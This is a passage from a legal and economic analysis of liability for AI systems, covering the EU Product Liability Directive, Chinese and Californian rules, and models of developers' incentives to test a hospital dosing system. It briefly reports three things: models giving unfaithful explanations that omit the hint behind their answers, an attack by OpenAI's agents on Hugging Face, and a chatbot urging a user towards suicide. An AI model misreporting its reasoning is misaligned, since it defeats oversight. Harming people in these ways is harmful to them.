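A legislature can avoid setting a threshold by deciding an AI system's legal category on other grounds, for example by declaring all commercial software to be a product. Autonomy and opacity can then affect what a claimant must prove or how much care a court expects. This avoids the instability of a category based on opacity. If engineers became better able to explain a dosing system, the patient would need less help from the court, but the liability rules would stay the same.

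The European Union took this approach in the Product Liability Directive (PLD), the European Parliament and Council's *Liability for defective products* (2024). The directive replaces one from 1985 and applies to products that reach the market after December 8, 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of carelessness, and no contract can take that protection away from an injured person. Its articles contain the rules, and the numbered "recitals" before them explain the rules.

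### Software as a product

The PLD defines a product as any movable thing and expressly includes software. The recitals give AI systems as an example and treat their developers as manufacturers. Software is a product whether the developer installs it on a hospital's computers, runs it in the cloud or sells it by subscription. The definition does not depend on autonomy or opacity, so all four versions of the dosing system would be products if a company sold them to hospitals.

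The PLD does not count information as a product, so it does not cover the contents of e-books and media files. It also excludes free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside any commercial activity. If a company builds such software into something it sells, the company, not the volunteers who wrote the software, is liable for defects in it.

Under the EU's Product Liability Directive (PLD), a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The expectations are those of the public at large, not of the particular victim. The European Law Institute is a nonprofit research body whose earlier proposals influenced the PLD. Its *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* (June 2026) points out that a court can apply this test to what the software does, without examining the code or comparing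 it with a correct version. That helps when a system is opaque, because the court would learn little from its code.

The test is also vague. A court hearing the overdosed patient's case would have to decide whether the public can expect a dosing system never to triple a dose, or only to do so less often than a pharmacist does. Lawyers disagree about whether the court may weigh the cost of a safer design, as American courts do, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

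Human approval protects the developer less than it might in the United States. Under Article 13, a manufacturer's liability to the victim is not reduced when someone else's act also contributed to the harm. If the opaque adviser recommends a triple dose and a nurse carelessly approves it, the patient can still recover the full amount from the developer, as long as a defect in the system caused the harm. The developer can still dispute causation. The European Law Institute notes that national law decides whether software caused an injury when its output only prompted a person to act, and the answer varies between countries. A system's autonomy can therefore make causation easier to prove, because with either controller no human decision comes between the software and the pump.

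### Defects that arise from learning

A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on the market, as when a garage ruins a car's brakes. This defence would be very useful to the developer of a system that keeps learning, since the version that hurt someone may not have existed on the day of sale.

The PLD restricts the defence in two ways. Under Article 7, a court assessing a defect must consider the effect of any ability to learn after release, and according to a recital, a company that designs a product able to "develop unexpected behaviour" remains liable for the harm this causes. Under Article 11, the defence is unavailable if the defect comes from software still within the manufacturer's control. Being able to supply updates is enough to count as control.

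Suppose the dosing system adjusts itself according to which recommendations clinicians accept. In one hospital, hurried night staff accept nearly every recommendation, and the recommended doses for patients with failing kidneys gradually rise over eight months. The developer cannot avoid liability by showing that the original version was safe, because it designed the system to learn from staff behaviour and could have sent an update. If the hospital had substantially changed the system by retraining it outside the developer's control, the hospital might count as the manufacturer of the new version.

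Claims under the PLD normally expire ten years after a product reaches the market. A substantial change, including one from continuous learning, makes the system a new product and starts a new ten-year period.

Unpredictability helped persuade the Hangzhou court to apply fault liability, but under the PLD it is a risk that the manufacturer accepted when it chose the design. The PLD's position is more convincing for a dosing system, whose developer can limit the range of doses before release, than for an open-ended chatbot.

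### From a plausible claim to a presumption

The patient must still prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but the PLD makes this easier in stages. A case brought by the patient who was overdosed because of the opaque adviser could go as follows.

1. The patient presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, such as a chart showing the kidney result beside the dose.
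2. The court orders the developer to disclose relevant evidence, for example its test results for patients with failing kidneys. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. It can also require the developer to present the material in a form that people can easily understand.
3. If the developer fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the system was defective.
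4. The court also presumes a defect if the patient shows that the system broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or that an obvious malfunction caused the damage.
5. Once there is a defect, the court presumes that it caused the harm if the harm is of a kind typical of that defect.
6. If the patient still faces "excessive difficulties" after disclosure, the court presumes the defect, the causal link or both, provided that the patient shows them to be likely.

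The developer can rebut each presumption. It might show that the laboratory had entered another patient's kidney result, so the system calculated correctly from the wrong data.

Each stage deals with a different cause of opacity. An order to disclose evidence overcomes secrecy, and an order to make it understandable helps people who lack expertise. The last presumption is for evidence that even experts can't understand. The recitals list machine learning among the things that can make a case too complex, and give as an example a causal link that a claimant could prove only by explaining "the inner workings of an AI system". The patient has to argue that the difficulties are excessive but doesn't have to prove it.

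The presumption about obvious malfunctions could make much of this unnecessary. The recitals give the example of a glass bottle that explodes in normal use. A triple dose is a fairly similar case if both sides agree on the right dose. The presumption is harder to apply to a chatbot because, as the European Law Institute explains, a court needs some idea of what the product should never do.

The fifth stage resolves a problem with statistical evidence. In the invented figures used earlier, the overdose caused three in four haemorrhages among overdosed patients, so no one could be certain about any single patient. Because haemorrhage is the typical result of too much blood thinner, the court presumes that the defect caused the haemorrhage once the patient has established the defect. The developer would then have to show that this patient would have bled anyway, which would be difficult given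 those figures.

How much the last presumption helps claimants depends on the country's standard of proof. German judges ordinarily require near certainty, while in Ireland a claimant wins if the claim is more likely true than not. Suppose a judge concludes from the evidence that there is a 70% chance the system was defective. A German claimant would ordinarily lose without the presumption but could win with it, since 70% is presumably "likely". An Irish claimant would win even without it. Unless courts read "likely" to mean less than a 50% chance, the presumption adds little in countries where the standard of proof is already low.

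### The development-risk defence

A manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The standard is the most advanced accessible knowledge, so a developer cannot rely on its own ignorance.

A system's opacity does not by itself give its developer this defence. If running the system on 500 patients with failing kidneys would have revealed the overdoses, the defect was discoverable, even though nobody could have located it inside the network. The defence is stronger when the system fails only under a combination of conditions that no tester had reason to try. The PLD does not specify when a defect counts as discoverable through a test that was possible but that nobody had thought of.

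The relevant period can also continue after the sale. The recitals refer to the state of knowledge for as long as the manufacturer controls the software. If researchers publish, 18 months after release, a way to detect the kidney error, a developer that can still send updates may lose the defence for later injuries. The discovery would also give patients better evidence, but the law would still classify the system as a product.

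Member states can keep existing rules that exclude the defence, or exclude it for specific types of product when the public interest justifies it. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025, updated August 2026) lists nine countries, including Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden, that have chosen to retain the defence, some with exceptions for particular sectors. Finland has never allowed it and plans to continue without it. If nobody could have discovered the defect, the patient would therefore receive compensation under the PLD in Finland but not in Sweden.

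### How many countries have met the deadline

A directive does not directly give people claims against private companies. Each member state has to write the rules into national law, and the deadline for the PLD is December 9, 2026. By December 4, at least four of the 27 had adopted their laws: Hungary, Lithuania, Croatia and Germany.

The fullest count, from late summer, is in Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's update. It found that the first three countries had finished, twelve more had drafts, seven had taken initial steps, and five (Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain) had made no known public progress. Germany's parliament then passed its law on October 8, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026), an article for small software businesses in Austria. Slovakia and the Netherlands also expected to adopt theirs in the autumn, so the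 total may now be higher. In Austria, the justice ministry sent a draft to parliament in late October, but the government had not introduced a bill by December 4.

In a country that misses the deadline, the patient would have to sue a private developer under the old national law. Courts there must interpret that law in line with the PLD as far as its wording allows. But lawyers disputed for years whether the 1985 rules covered software, so the developer could still argue that its system is not a product.

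### A tool or a service

The PLD covers software that a company supplies as an online service, but it does not cover services as such. This leaves unclear whether someone who types a question into a chatbot on a company's server is using the company's software or receiving a service that the company provides with that software.

The European Law Institute proposes asking who primarily uses the software. A company that sells a defective car has supplied a product, while a taxi firm that carries passengers in the same car provides a service. Four criteria help identify the user: who chose the software over other ways of doing the job, who decides when it runs, who enters the data or instructions, and who first checks the output. The proposal is tentative and does not bind any court.

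A companion chatbot, which people use for company and advice, is clearly a product under this test. The user chooses to talk to it, starts each conversation, types the messages and judges the replies. In one of the institute's examples, which is close to *Garcia*, a chatbot urges a lonely user towards suicide, and the user attempts it and is badly injured. The chatbot is a product for deciding the provider's liability, but the user would still have to prove that it was defective and that the defect caused the injury.

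The institute also reads the exclusion for information narrowly, which would make it somewhat easier for a European court to separate an app's flaws from its ideas than it was for Judge Conway. In its example, a social media user posts a recipe for a horseradish poultice to treat a skin disease and mistypes the application time as eight hours instead of eight minutes. If the platform's AI only displays the post, the mistake is information and product liability does not apply. If the AI composes its own recipe and writes eight hours, the AI's functioning has caused the injury and product liability can apply. Product liability can also apply if the AI has learned to pick out the one wrong recipe from many correct ones. Chatbots that look up documents before answering will produce harder cases, because one reply can mix quoted text with the model's own additions.

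The table below shows the results for the dosing systems. The last column covers a variation in which the hospital sends patient records to an outside company, whose pharmacists run the software and send back a dose.

| | Advisers | Controllers | Outside dosing company |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who chose the software?** | The hospital | The hospital | The company |
| **Who decides when it runs?** | Hospital staff | The hospital switches it on, then it runs by itself | The company |
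| **Who enters the data?** | Hospital staff | The hospital's record system | The company |
| **Who first checks the output?** | The nurse | Hospital staff, if anyone | The company's pharmacists |
| **Likely category** | Product | Product | Service |

Whether staff can check the system's reasons makes no difference. A nurse who sees only a number is still the first person who can question it. In all four original versions, the developer supplies a product and the hospital uses it to provide a service. The institute reaches the same conclusion for a hospital that uses AI to look for cancer.

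Autonomy has more influence on this test than the table suggests. If a hospital chooses a controller that runs on the developer's servers, collects its own data, decides when to recalculate, and alerts the developer's engineers when something looks wrong, the other three criteria favour treating the developer as the user, which would make the controller a service. The more a remote system does by itself, the more easily its developer could argue that it falls outside product law. The institute probably does not intend this, since it treats a self-driving car as a product even when a taxi firm buys it. Courts could prevent this by attributing whatever the software does by itself to the party that put it to work, in this case the hospital.

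Even a service provider can be liable under the PLD if it made the defective software it uses. The institute relies on *Veedfald* (2001), in which the Court of Justice applied product liability to a Danish hospital that had prepared a defective fluid for flushing a donor kidney, although the fluid never went on sale. By analogy, the outside dosing company would be liable as a manufacturer if it had written its own software, but not if it had bought the software from someone else. The institute is unsure whether the analogy holds when software and service are closely interwoven, as on a social media platform.

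### Fault as the default in China

China's Supreme People's Court has kept fault liability as the general rule and made autonomy and opacity factors in deciding fault. On September 7, 2026, it issued its 24-provision Opinions on Adjudicating Disputes Involving Artificial Intelligence in Accordance with the Law. Zhao explains in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes* that the Opinions are a policy document, not legislation or a formal judicial interpretation. They create no new law, but lower courts give such guidance considerable weight.

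Under the Opinions, a person harmed by an AI system must prove fault unless existing law provides otherwise. In judging fault, courts should consider the system's autonomy and technological transparency, the potential risks, the precautions the parties took, and their ability to foresee and control the risks. The AI itself bears no responsibility. The court explained that heavier liability could discourage innovation while the industry is young, a reason the Hangzhou court also gave.

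Listing autonomy and transparency as factors does not determine which side they help. The developer of the opaque controller could argue that it is less to blame because nobody could have predicted that dose. The patient could reply that a careful company would have set a dose limit before connecting a system that nobody understands to an infusion pump. The patient has the better argument where a cheap precaution was available, but a court could accept either argument while applying the same factor. Two provincial courts might therefore treat the same system in opposite ways until higher courts give more detailed guidance.

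A system's category also still matters because of the exception for existing law. A claimant may not have to prove fault if they persuade a court that a dosing system falls under China's no-fault rule for defective products. The Hangzhou court's reasoning about general chatbots does not rule out that argument.

The Opinions also let a generative AI provider avoid paying compensation if it promptly deletes infringing content after receiving notice, as Lv (2026) reports in *China's Top Court Issues First AI Judicial Ruling Guidance*. Si Yanli, deputy director of the court's research office, justified this by saying that providers cannot review every result individually. Here the lack of human approval, which is part of what makes a system autonomous, clearly favours the provider. The rule works for a fake video that stays online, because deleting it limits the harm. It would be little use for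 a wrong dose, because the patient would already have received it by the time anyone notified the provider.

Proving the claim also remains harder for the patient than it would be in Europe. In copyright cases, as Zhao describes, courts may require a developer that denies infringement to produce evidence about its training data and how its model operates. A similar order in an injury case would help the patient get information that the developer keeps secret. But under ordinary fault liability, the patient would still lose if the records didn't show what went wrong.

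### California and the AI LEAD Act

California's AB 316, in force since January 1, 2026, removes a single defence. Defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still present other defences, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people.

AB 316 does not make AI a product or create any new liability. A patient in Los Angeles would still have to prove carelessness or a defect. If the opaque controller set the dose, its developer could not argue that the system had made its own decision. It could still argue that the hospital had supplied the wrong kidney result, or that no reasonable developer would have foreseen the error. The foreseeability argument can come very close to the forbidden one, because "the system did something we could not have expected"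 is both a claim about foreseeability and a description of autonomy. Courts will have to separate the two, and could sensibly do so by asking whether the developer could have foreseen the general kind of harm, as Judge Conway did in *Garcia*.

The statute may be most useful for stopping defendants from treating the software as a separate wrongdoer. It blocks arguments like the one Air Canada made about its chatbot, and it applies equally to companies that build a system and those that only use one.

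The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would instead classify AI systems as products throughout the United States. The bill would allow claims in federal court for defective design, inadequate warnings, broken express warranties and unreasonably dangerous systems. Its definition of AI systems includes software that only makes recommendations, so it would cover a dosing system even if the system had little autonomy and explained its recommendations clearly.

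Calling every AI system a product would end disputes like the one over whether ChatGPT is a product or a service, but it would not make liability strict for every claim. The bill's test for defective design is based on reasonable care, so courts would ask much the same questions as in a negligence case. The bill also has no equivalent of the PLD's presumption for claimants who face excessive difficulty in proving their case. It was still pending in the Senate in June 2026, according to the European Law Institute. If Congress does not pass it before the current session ends on January 3, 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

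### Lost money, unfair decisions and the withdrawn directive

The PLD compensates people for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property they do not use exclusively for work, and loss of private data. It does not cover pure economic loss, which is financial loss that does not result from any of these harms. Suppose an AI agent managing a customer's savings loses €40,000 in a bad trade and corrupts a folder of family photographs that costs €300 to restore. The customer could claim the €300 under the PLD but not the €40,000.

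This gap matters more as people give AI agents access to their money. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) gives the example of JPMorgan, which leaves losses from an AI agent with the customer. The customer may still have a claim under contract law, but the company usually writes the contract. One reason for the exclusion is that a single faulty trading program could bankrupt its developer by causing small losses to millions of people. But the program's autonomy makes it hard for a customer to stop the losses in time.

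Discrimination and breaches of privacy do not trigger liability under the PLD either, so Derek Mobley could not use it to claim for job applications that software rejected. Companies cannot claim under it, so Hugging Face would have no case for the attack by OpenAI's agents, even if the models were defective.

In 2022, the European Commission proposed a second directive, the AI Liability Directive, to help with claims that depend on fault. It would have kept each country's rules on fault but made evidence easier to obtain and let courts presume, under certain conditions, that a defendant's proven fault had caused the AI system's output. This would have helped people who sue over services, and those who suffer discrimination or financial loss in countries whose law already allows such claims. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law.

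Its withdrawal is again in dispute. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a European Parliament debate in October 2026 in which Socialist and Green members called for a new liability law. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wants it to include the testing and development of AI, which would cover incidents like the Hugging Face attack. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the EU already has a full rulebook in its AI Act. But the Act mainly sets out what companies must do before and after releasing a system, and fines for breaking those rules do not compensate victims. Parts of the Act are also not yet in force.

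Without the second directive, the distinction between product and service matters more. If the outside dosing company bought its software and its pharmacists passed on an overdose, the patient could sue the software's developer using the PLD's presumptions, but could sue the company only under the fault rules and procedures of national law. The two claims over the same haemorrhage would have different standards of proof, even if both relied on the same computer records.

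### When proof is too hard

The PLD does not define "excessive difficulties", and countries are already writing the phrase into law differently. Reed Smith finds that the Finnish and Swedish proposals use less demanding language, which could make the presumption easier to obtain there. The PLD generally forbids member states from adopting stricter or more lenient rules, so courts may have to decide whether these differences are lawful.

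Disclosure will vary too. Freeman and colleagues report that Denmark's draft lets courts order a defendant to create new documents by compiling or organising existing information. Finland's draft confines orders to how the defendant presents existing evidence, and rules out fines to enforce them. A Finnish claimant might therefore receive less evidence but find it easier to show that the remaining difficulty is too great.

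Parties are likely to dispute whether the cost of proof matters. Suppose an expert could test the dosing system thoroughly for €200,000, and the patient's injury is worth €150,000. Proof is possible, but no sensible patient would pay for it. The recitals direct courts to consider the complexity of the product, the technology, the data and the causal link, but do not mention the expense of an expert. A court that considers only whether proof is technically possible would deny the presumption to many patients with small claims. A court that also considers cost would grant it fairly often, including for systems that are expensive to investigate but not opaque.

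Developers will also have reason to argue that their systems are easy to understand. A developer could disclose thousands of pages of test results, along with the model's own fluent explanation for the fatal dose, and claim that the patient has everything needed to prove the case. In the experiments on medical questions, models often left out the hint that had changed their answer, which is a reason to test such an explanation before accepting it. Judges will have to decide who pays for that test before they can decide whether the case is too hard to prove.

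## How each category changes the incentive to test

A developer can test for dangerous faults before anyone gets hurt, but testing costs money and may reveal faults that are expensive to fix. Economists who study liability ask how much of the harm a company expects to pay for, because a company that pays for little of it has little financial reason to prevent it. Herbosch (2025) takes this approach in *Liability for AI Agents* and finds that AI fits traditional liability rules better than scholars who stress its opacity and unpredictability have assumed. In an article for Lawfare, he concludes that negligence and product liability need targeted adjustments rather than sweeping reform.

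### An illustrative model

Suppose the developer of the hospital dosing system can spend $2 million on a thorough test before release. The test will reveal a fault in how the system handles kidney results, and fixing it will cost another $1 million. If the developer doesn't fix it, the expected harm to patients is $10 million. These figures are illustrative, and the developer in this example cares only about money.

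Testing and fixing cost $3 million and prevent $10 million of harm, so they are plainly worthwhile for society. The developer, however, compares the $3 million with what it expects to pay in compensation. If it bears a share *s* of the harm, it tests only if

s × $10 million > $3 million,

which means that *s* must exceed 30%.

| Rule | Share the developer bears | Cost of not testing | Cost of testing and fixing | Does it test? |
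|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Full strict liability** | 100% | $10 million | $3 million | Yes |
| **Fault liability**; 20% of victims can prove fault | 20% | $2 million | $3 million | No |
| **Presumption**; 70% of victims succeed | 70% | $7 million | $3 million | Yes |
| **Agent-like liability**; the hospital pays and recovers 25% from the developer | 25% | $2.5 million | $3 million | No |

Under fault liability, a developer who skips the test is careless, because the $3 million test would have prevented $10 million of harm. But four out of five victims can't prove the developer was careless, so the developer pays only $2 million in damages and saves $1 million by skipping the test.

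The legal category affects this result only by changing the share. American product law does not impose full strict liability for most design defects, because the patient usually has to show that a safer alternative existed. If only 20% of patients could show that, classifying the system as a product would not change the developer's choice.

A court could also raise the share of victims who win without changing the category. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, would keep negligence for foundation models (large general-purpose models that other companies build on) but add a malfunction doctrine like the one in product liability, which lets some victims win without identifying the exact error. If 70% of victims won with the help of this doctrine, the developer would test.

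In *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, Logue goes further and proposes a federal compensation scheme, modelled on workers' compensation, for some uses of AI. Victims would receive scheduled benefits from an administrative body and would lose the right to sue under state law for the harms the scheme covers. Scheduled benefits may not cover the whole loss, but the developer could still have an incentive to test. A scheme that charged the developer 60% of every loss would cost it $6 million, twice the price of testing and fixing. Logue would not use the scheme for financial and legal AI, where he prefers existing tort and fiduciary duties.

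### Who is able to prevent the harm

The agent-like result may be better than it looks, because the hospital side still bears $7.5 million and would gain from paying the developer to test. A payment of $500,000 would be enough, since the developer already saves $2.5 million by testing. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) describes this kind of bargain. The paper assumes that the company providing a model is not liable for accidents, while the companies using it bear safety-related costs. Those companies can train a safer version on their own data or pay the provider for more safety training.

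The bargain is harder to reach with many customers. If 40 hospitals use the dosing system, each bears $187,500 of the harm. Three of them would together gain enough to cover the $500,000, but each would prefer that others paid. They may also not know that the fault exists, because nobody has run the test that would reveal it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes from Steven Shavell's work on accident law that if several parties can each reduce a risk, any party the rule leaves unexposed will tend to invest too little.

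By the same reasoning, the developer should not always pay for everything. In *The Law and Economics of AI Liability* (2022), Buiten, de Streel and Peitz argue that autonomy tends to move control from users to producers, which may justify moving liability too. But the hospital still chooses where to use the system and what data to feed it. Buiten and colleagues also wrote a 2021 report for a think tank, with support from its members Google and Vodafone. That report recommends keeping operators liable as well, partly so that they supervise the system and install updates.

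Suppose each hospital's laboratory formats kidney results slightly differently, and checking those formats would cost the hospitals $500,000 in total and prevent a further $2 million of harm that no test by the developer would reveal. If the developer pays for all harm, the hospitals have no financial reason to check. If each side bears half, the hospitals check, because $500,000 is less than their $1 million share of the harm prevented, and the developer tests, because $3 million is less than its $5 million share. If the developer bears only 25%, as in the agent-like example, the hospitals still check but the developer doesn't test.

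Recent economic models treat this division as the main problem. *Optimal Liability Rules for Combined Human-AI Health Care Decisions* (Chopard and Musy, 2025) models a producer and a medical user who can both take precautions, and compares strict liability, negligence and hybrids in which the two face different rules. In *Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules* (Obidzinski and Oytana, 2025), the manufacturer chooses how accurate to make an advisory system, and users may trust its predictions too much. *Artificial intelligence, inattention and liability rules* (Obidzinski and Oytana, 2024) treats autonomy as an investment by the manufacturer, which decides how many situations the system can handle without a person. The liability rule can influence that decision.

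None of the four rules works well if the harm could exceed everything the developer owns. Suppose the $10 million of expected harm is a 1% chance of a $1 billion disaster, and the developer has assets of $50 million. It can lose no more than those assets, so its expected payment is only $500,000, or 5% of the expected harm, which is too little to make it test even under full strict liability.

In *Product Safety in the Age of AI*, Chen and Hua study products that can cause both ordinary accidents and extreme harm. They find that making companies pay more than the actual loss for ordinary accidents can discourage excessive autonomy and benefit society, even if it reduces research and development. Liability alone cannot produce the ideal result when the research is aimed specifically at the extreme risk. In a later version of the paper, Chen and Hua add that regulation limiting such risks can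 do better. A regulator can require testing in advance, when the developer can still afford it.

### When a test creates evidence

A test also produces records, and American courts can order a developer to hand them over. A report that describes the kidney fault is about the best evidence a patient could have. Mukherjee and Chang point out that internal risk assessments can supply the probabilities and losses needed for Learned Hand's negligence formula. A court would otherwise have to estimate these figures.

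If the records raised the proportion of victims who can prove fault from 20% to 80%, the developer would have three options:

- If it never looks, it expects to pay $2 million.
- If it tests and fixes the fault, it pays $3 million.
- If it tests and leaves the fault, it expects to pay $10 million, made up of $2 million for the test and $8 million in compensation.

An American jury might add punitive damages in the last case, because the developer knew about the danger and did nothing.

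A developer that was certain to fix whatever it found would not mind the records. They discourage testing when it fears finding something expensive. Take a quick test that costs only $300,000, and suppose that the fix is equally likely to cost $1 million, for a missing dose ceiling, or $7 million, for retraining the whole model. If the records stayed secret, the developer would fix the cheap fault but leave the expensive one and expect to pay $2 million for it. Its average cost would be

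$0.3 million + ½ × $1 million + ½ × $2 million = $1.8 million.

If a court cannot see the records, testing costs the developer less on average than the $2 million cost of not testing, so it would run the test. If a court can see the records, the developer also has to repair the expensive fault, because the $7 million repair is less than the $8 million cost of leaving the fault in place. This raises the average cost of testing to $4.3 million, so the developer doesn't test, even though testing would have prevented an average of $10 million of harm.

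Keeping test records out of court would lead the developer to test, but it would still make only half of the repairs. Making the developer pay more if it doesn't test works better. If 70% of victims can win without the records, a developer that doesn't test will pay $7 million, so it will instead spend $4.3 million to test and fix either kind of fault. Allowing the records in court then does little to weaken its incentives.

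Repairs can create evidence too. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) notes that lawyers advise companies to think carefully before redesigning a product during a lawsuit, since the new design may suggest that the old one was defective. State rules on such evidence vary. Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence generally stops a plaintiff from proving a defect with repairs made after an injury, but it doesn't protect a test report written before the sale.

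Galasso and Luo also find that the availability of public reports about medical devices significantly affected the likelihood of litigation. They compare two FDA reporting systems. The FDA normally publishes reports of device injuries and malfunctions, but between 1999 and 2019 it collected reports on 100 product categories in a separate system that it never disclosed. A developer that controls the only logs of its AI system's failures has an advantage over injured users similar to that of a manufacturer whose reports were undisclosed.

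### Making developers look

A regulator can require testing whether or not anyone gets hurt, as with clinical trials for new drugs. Under fault liability, the developer in the model saves $1 million by not testing. A $5 million fine with a 25% chance of detection would cost it $1.25 million on average, so it would test. Once the test has revealed the fault, the threat of disclosure becomes useful, because the developer would rather spend $1 million on a repair than $8 million on compensation.

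A duty to test doesn't guarantee a good test. The developer could test the system on 10,000 cases in which nearly every patient had healthy kidneys, pass, and file the certificate. The law would have to specify which groups and conditions the test must cover, or leave a court to judge whether the test was adequate. The Future of Life Institute's model bill takes the second approach by listing the adequacy of pre-deployment testing among the factors for deciding whether a frontier model is defective.

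A developer's failure to test can also help a patient prove carelessness. Mukherjee and Chang regard a lack of rigorous adversarial testing, in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave, as strong evidence that the developer breached its duty of care. But many American courts do not treat failure to test as a separate wrong. The patient still has to show that a proper test would have revealed a defect or danger, and that the developer's response would have prevented the injury.

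This requirement can move the cost of the test from the developer to the patient. If the developer never ran the $2 million test, the patient's expert may have to run it to show what it would have found, and that could cost more than the claim is worth. A court could prevent this by presuming that the missing test would have found the fault, unless the developer proves otherwise. The developer would then have to pay for the test eventually, and it is cheaper to run it before the injuries happen.

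The development-risk defence can discourage developers from inventing new tests. Under the PLD, it does not protect a developer that skipped an available test. But suppose no existing test can find the kidney fault, and inventing one would cost $4 million. Without the defence, a strictly liable developer would invent the test and fix the fault for $5 million, because it would otherwise owe $10 million. With the defence, it would owe nothing for a fault that nobody could discover, so inventing the test would cost it $4 million and leave it with a fault it then had to repair.

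A rival or a university might still invent the test. Since the defence depends on the most advanced accessible knowledge, publishing the test would remove the defence for every developer in the field. Developers therefore have some reason to keep new methods secret and little reason to pay for public research into them. Rules that require only industry practice, like the Hangzhou court's standard for reliability, create a similar problem. A company can meet them by running the same tests as its competitors, even if those tests all miss the same fault.

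### How developers could avoid a threshold

If crossing a legal threshold changes a developer's costs by $1 million, the developer will pay up to $1 million to be on the cheaper side. That spending may not make the system any safer. Which side is cheaper depends on the legal consequences of crossing the threshold.

If a law imposed full strict liability on systems that act without human approval and fault liability on all others, the developer of a dosing controller that acts without approval would spend $3 million to test and fix it. If the developer instead spent $100,000 on a screen where a nurse approves each dose, it would skip the test and expect to pay $2 million under fault liability, saving $900,000 in total. A nurse who approves 300 doses in a shift and looks at each for five seconds spends 25 minutes on the task and probably catches very few errors.

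The approval screen also gives the patient someone else to blame, the nurse who approved the dose. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* warns that the supervisor who approves the last step is exposed to liability, while the designer of the component that caused the error is not. Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, writes that regulators around the world have instinctively chosen human oversight as their response to opaque and autonomous systems. A hospital could test whether such oversight works by mixing known wrong doses into a simulated shift and counting how many the nurses reject. A threshold that counted only effective approval would be harder to avoid, but every ward that uses the system would need this kind of test.

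Under the opposite rule, high autonomy moves a system out of product law and into an agent-like category. The developer would then remove a useful human approval step, because doing so would save it $500,000. In the product category, with a presumption of defect, it spends $3 million on testing and fixing the system. In the agent-like category, it does neither and expects to pay $2.5 million.

Opacity creates the same two temptations. If nothing depends on the category, a developer may withhold explanations to make claims harder to prove. Suppose that showing the calculation behind each dose would let 50% of victims prove fault instead of 20%. If the developer hides the calculation, it expects to pay $2 million in compensation. Showing it would raise that to $5 million, so the developer would instead spend $3 million on testing and fixing the system. Hiding the calculation therefore saves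 the developer $1 million.

If opaque systems carry strict liability, developers have a reason to add explanations, but only ones good enough to pass the legal test, and a model's unfaithful reasons might pass. A rule about missing records is harder to satisfy superficially. *Acting with AI* (2026) accepts that strict liability serves victims better when evidence of how a person and an AI system interacted is genuinely unavailable, but argues that missing evidence is not neutral if the developer or deployer controlled the logging. A court that applied the 70% presumption whenever logs were missing would give developers and deployers a financial reason to keep them.

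Relabelling a product as a service can be just as easy. The developer could host the software, hire two pharmacists to sign off its output and sell hospitals a finished dose. This might be an improvement if the pharmacists checked the doses carefully, but it would pay even if they did not. In the model, moving from a product presumption to ordinary fault liability saves $1 million, which is more than the pharmacists' signatures would cost. The developer would gain much less in Europe, where a service provider may still be liable as the manufacturer of defective software it wrote.

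*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of mock jurors, uses the term "liability cliffs" for points at which a small change in assigned fault causes a large change in who pays. It tests whether jurors adjust the percentages to get around such rules. Earlier work by Best and Donohue, which the study cites, provides evidence that real juries do. Juries were less likely to put a victim's fault above 50% in states that deny compensation to victims who are mostly at fault than in states that only reduce it. A threshold for autonomy could have the same effect. Experts on both sides could argue about whether a system was 49% or 51% autonomous, and jurors could choose the number that compensates the patient.

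Colorado's 2026 law on automated decisions avoids this kind of cliff. In discrimination suits over important decisions that an automated system materially influenced, the law assigns the developer and the deployer each a share of the fault. A nominal approval step might still shift that split by a few percentage points, but it wouldn't move the whole case into a different category. Those few points could matter in the model, where a developer tests with a 31% share but not with 29%.

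### What happened when product liability grew

Under the model's assumptions, higher expected liability leads to safer products. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, doubt that liability has had this effect for many widely sold products. They argue that companies already have reason to make products safe, because customers avoid products that hurt people and regulators punish violations. Liability is worth having only if the extra safety, better purchasing decisions and compensation it brings justify its cost. They estimate that legal expenses come to more than a dollar for every dollar that reaches a victim.

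They rely on three groups of studies, each covering a period in which litigation increased sharply.

- **Small aircraft.** The industry's liability costs rose from $24 million in 1976 to $210 million in 1986. Fatal accident rates kept falling, but more slowly than before.
- **Cars.** John Graham's statistical analysis of the years 1950 to 1988 found no detectable effect of liability on deaths. In five case studies, including the Ford Pinto's fuel tank, Graham found that liability was never necessary for the safety improvement, though it sometimes helped or hastened it.
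- **The vaccine against diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus.** Lawsuits rose from an average of two a year in 1978–1980 to 217 a year in 1985–1987, and the vaccine stayed essentially the same.

Goldberg and Zipursky (2010), in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law*, reply that these studies are too few and too rough to justify abolishing a body of law. Aircraft and vaccines are also unusual. An aircraft maker has to prevent crashes for its planes to be useful, and biology and regulation leave a vaccine maker few alternative designs. Goldberg and Zipursky cite interviews with executives of large companies, published by George Eads and Peter Reuter in 1983, in which product liability influenced design more than regulation or reputation did. But the executives often could not tell what changes the law called for, which is a problem if the aim is to get companies to run a particular test.

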